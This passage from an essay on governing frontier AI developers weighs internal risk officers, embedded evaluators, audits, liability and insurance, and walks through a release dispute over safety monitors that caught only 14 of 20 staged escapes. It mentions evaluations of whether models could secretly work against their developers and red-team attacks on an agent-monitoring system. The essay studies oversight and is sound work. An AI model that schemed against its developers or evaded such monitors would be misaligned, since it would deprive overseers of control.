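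Executives are likely to object most to delay, and Schuett concedes that audit causes some. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. But he argues that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet's shares lost 9% of their value, about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, though, and an investor who cared only about avoiding embarrassment would want better demonstrations rather than audit.

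Suppose a month's delay costs $300 million. The delay is worth that to society if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but no risk officer could show that a month of review had achieved it. A board could look instead at what each delay produced, such as a repaired monitor or a test that staff had to run again. It should probably shorten the next review if four in a row have changed nothing.

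Developers already employ many safety specialists, so a second group repeating their virology tests would waste time. Gomez and colleagues note that developers also commission outside tests of their models, but find little evidence that anyone checks company-wide controls or whether a developer obeys its own framework. A risk function would add the most by checking these. It should also combine the reports that reach the board, because directors who get too many suffer from what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue" and may not notice when two reports contradict each other.

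### Outside evaluators, auditors and insurers

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This is close to what a bank examiner does, except that the AI developer decides whom to let in.

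Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If its evaluators upset Anthropic, Accenture could lose far more than the evaluation fee.

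METR is better placed because it accepts no payment for this work, although developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Still, small teams can find a lot when their task is narrow. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

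OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
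- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are mixed. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI vouches for the information or Apollo confirms it some other way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff talk to each other, and can speak only to certain people. He considers the four organisations good choices but concludes, as do the three dismissed researchers, that the access falls well short of what Altman promised.

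None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which an internal auditor would normally check first. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release models. That would come closer to the work of a risk function.

Evaluators can also lack the power to act on an important finding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after METR's November report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. That policy leaves it to Anthropic to decide whether it has crossed the threshold. The company had also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that revealing what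 drove the acceleration would disclose commercial secrets and help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

His reason is plausible, but outsiders still cannot judge who is right about the threshold. An independent risk officer could read the redacted pages and ask the directors to settle the question. So evaluators and a risk officer are more useful together. The evaluators have less to lose by criticising the company, and the officer can be present when executives make the decision.

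Yearly external audits like those Illinois will require are less flexible than an internal risk function. However, external auditors don't have to worry about their place in the company, and those who audit several developers can tell when one is unusually careless.

Legal liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Even if the developer in the earlier example had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would count only $1 billion of the $5 billion expected loss, because it has only $100 billion to lose. Liability therefore does more to prevent accidents that a company can afford than to prevent catastrophes.

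Compulsory insurance would bring in someone who loses money when controls are weak, unlike an auditor, who earns the same fee either way. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer whose monitors missed too many staged escapes. But the policy would be hard to price. To break even on $1 billion of cover, the insurer would need $10 million a year if the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, and $100,000 if it is 0.01%. Staff at the same developer might give estimates that far apart. The insurer would also set a maximum payout, so the largest harms would remain uncovered.

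### One release dispute under three designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 22 May the risk officer's staff find that the company's monitors caught only 14 of 20 staged escapes, although the safety case assumes they catch 95%. The officer wants to repair the monitors first, which would delay the release by eight weeks. The head of research says the staged escapes were unrealistic. A rival will probably release a similar model in July.

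If the officer reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive settles the argument. He has known the head of research for years and has promised customers a June release. He might agree to have staff watch the new model more closely, and then release it on time. The directors could read about the disagreement at the end of the quarter, in a summary he has approved.

With a double reporting line, the officer also writes to the chair of the board's risk committee on 22 May. A determined chair might arrange a call within days, hear both sides and ask an outside evaluator to look at the staged escapes. But the company does not have to wait for the board before releasing the model. If the directors cannot meet until 3 June, customers will already be using it, and the officer will have to persuade the board to withdraw the model instead of delaying its release.

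If the officer can stop the release until the board rules, the chief executive, rather than the officer, needs a board meeting and has to explain why the company should go ahead with monitors that missed six of 20 escapes. If six directors attend and split three to three, the model is not released under this design, but it is released under a double reporting line.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chief executive accepts one objection in five, and the board sides with the officer in half of the disputes it hears in time. With a double reporting line, the board hears 60% of disputes in time. If the officer can stop a release, the board hears all of them in time, but each stop it overrules delays the release by two weeks.

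| Design | Objections that lead to a repair | Average delay per objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the chief executive | 20% | 1.6 weeks |
| Double reporting line | 44% | 3.5 weeks |
| Can stop the release until the board rules | 60% | 5.6 weeks |

The only reason the double reporting line does worse than the power to stop a release is that some warnings arrive too late. If the company had to send the officer's opinion to the directors two weeks before every release, and the board always met in that time, the double reporting line would also reach 60%. A chief executive might accept that rule more readily than a veto. The rule would not help if the board were divided, or if staff discovered a problem the day before a release.

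The results depend more on the directors than on the design. If the directors sided with the officer in only one in five disputes, the power to stop would lead to a repair in 36% of cases, less than the double reporting line achieves with the more willing board. The table also treats sound and mistaken objections alike and assumes that the chief executive cannot dismiss the officer before the board meets.
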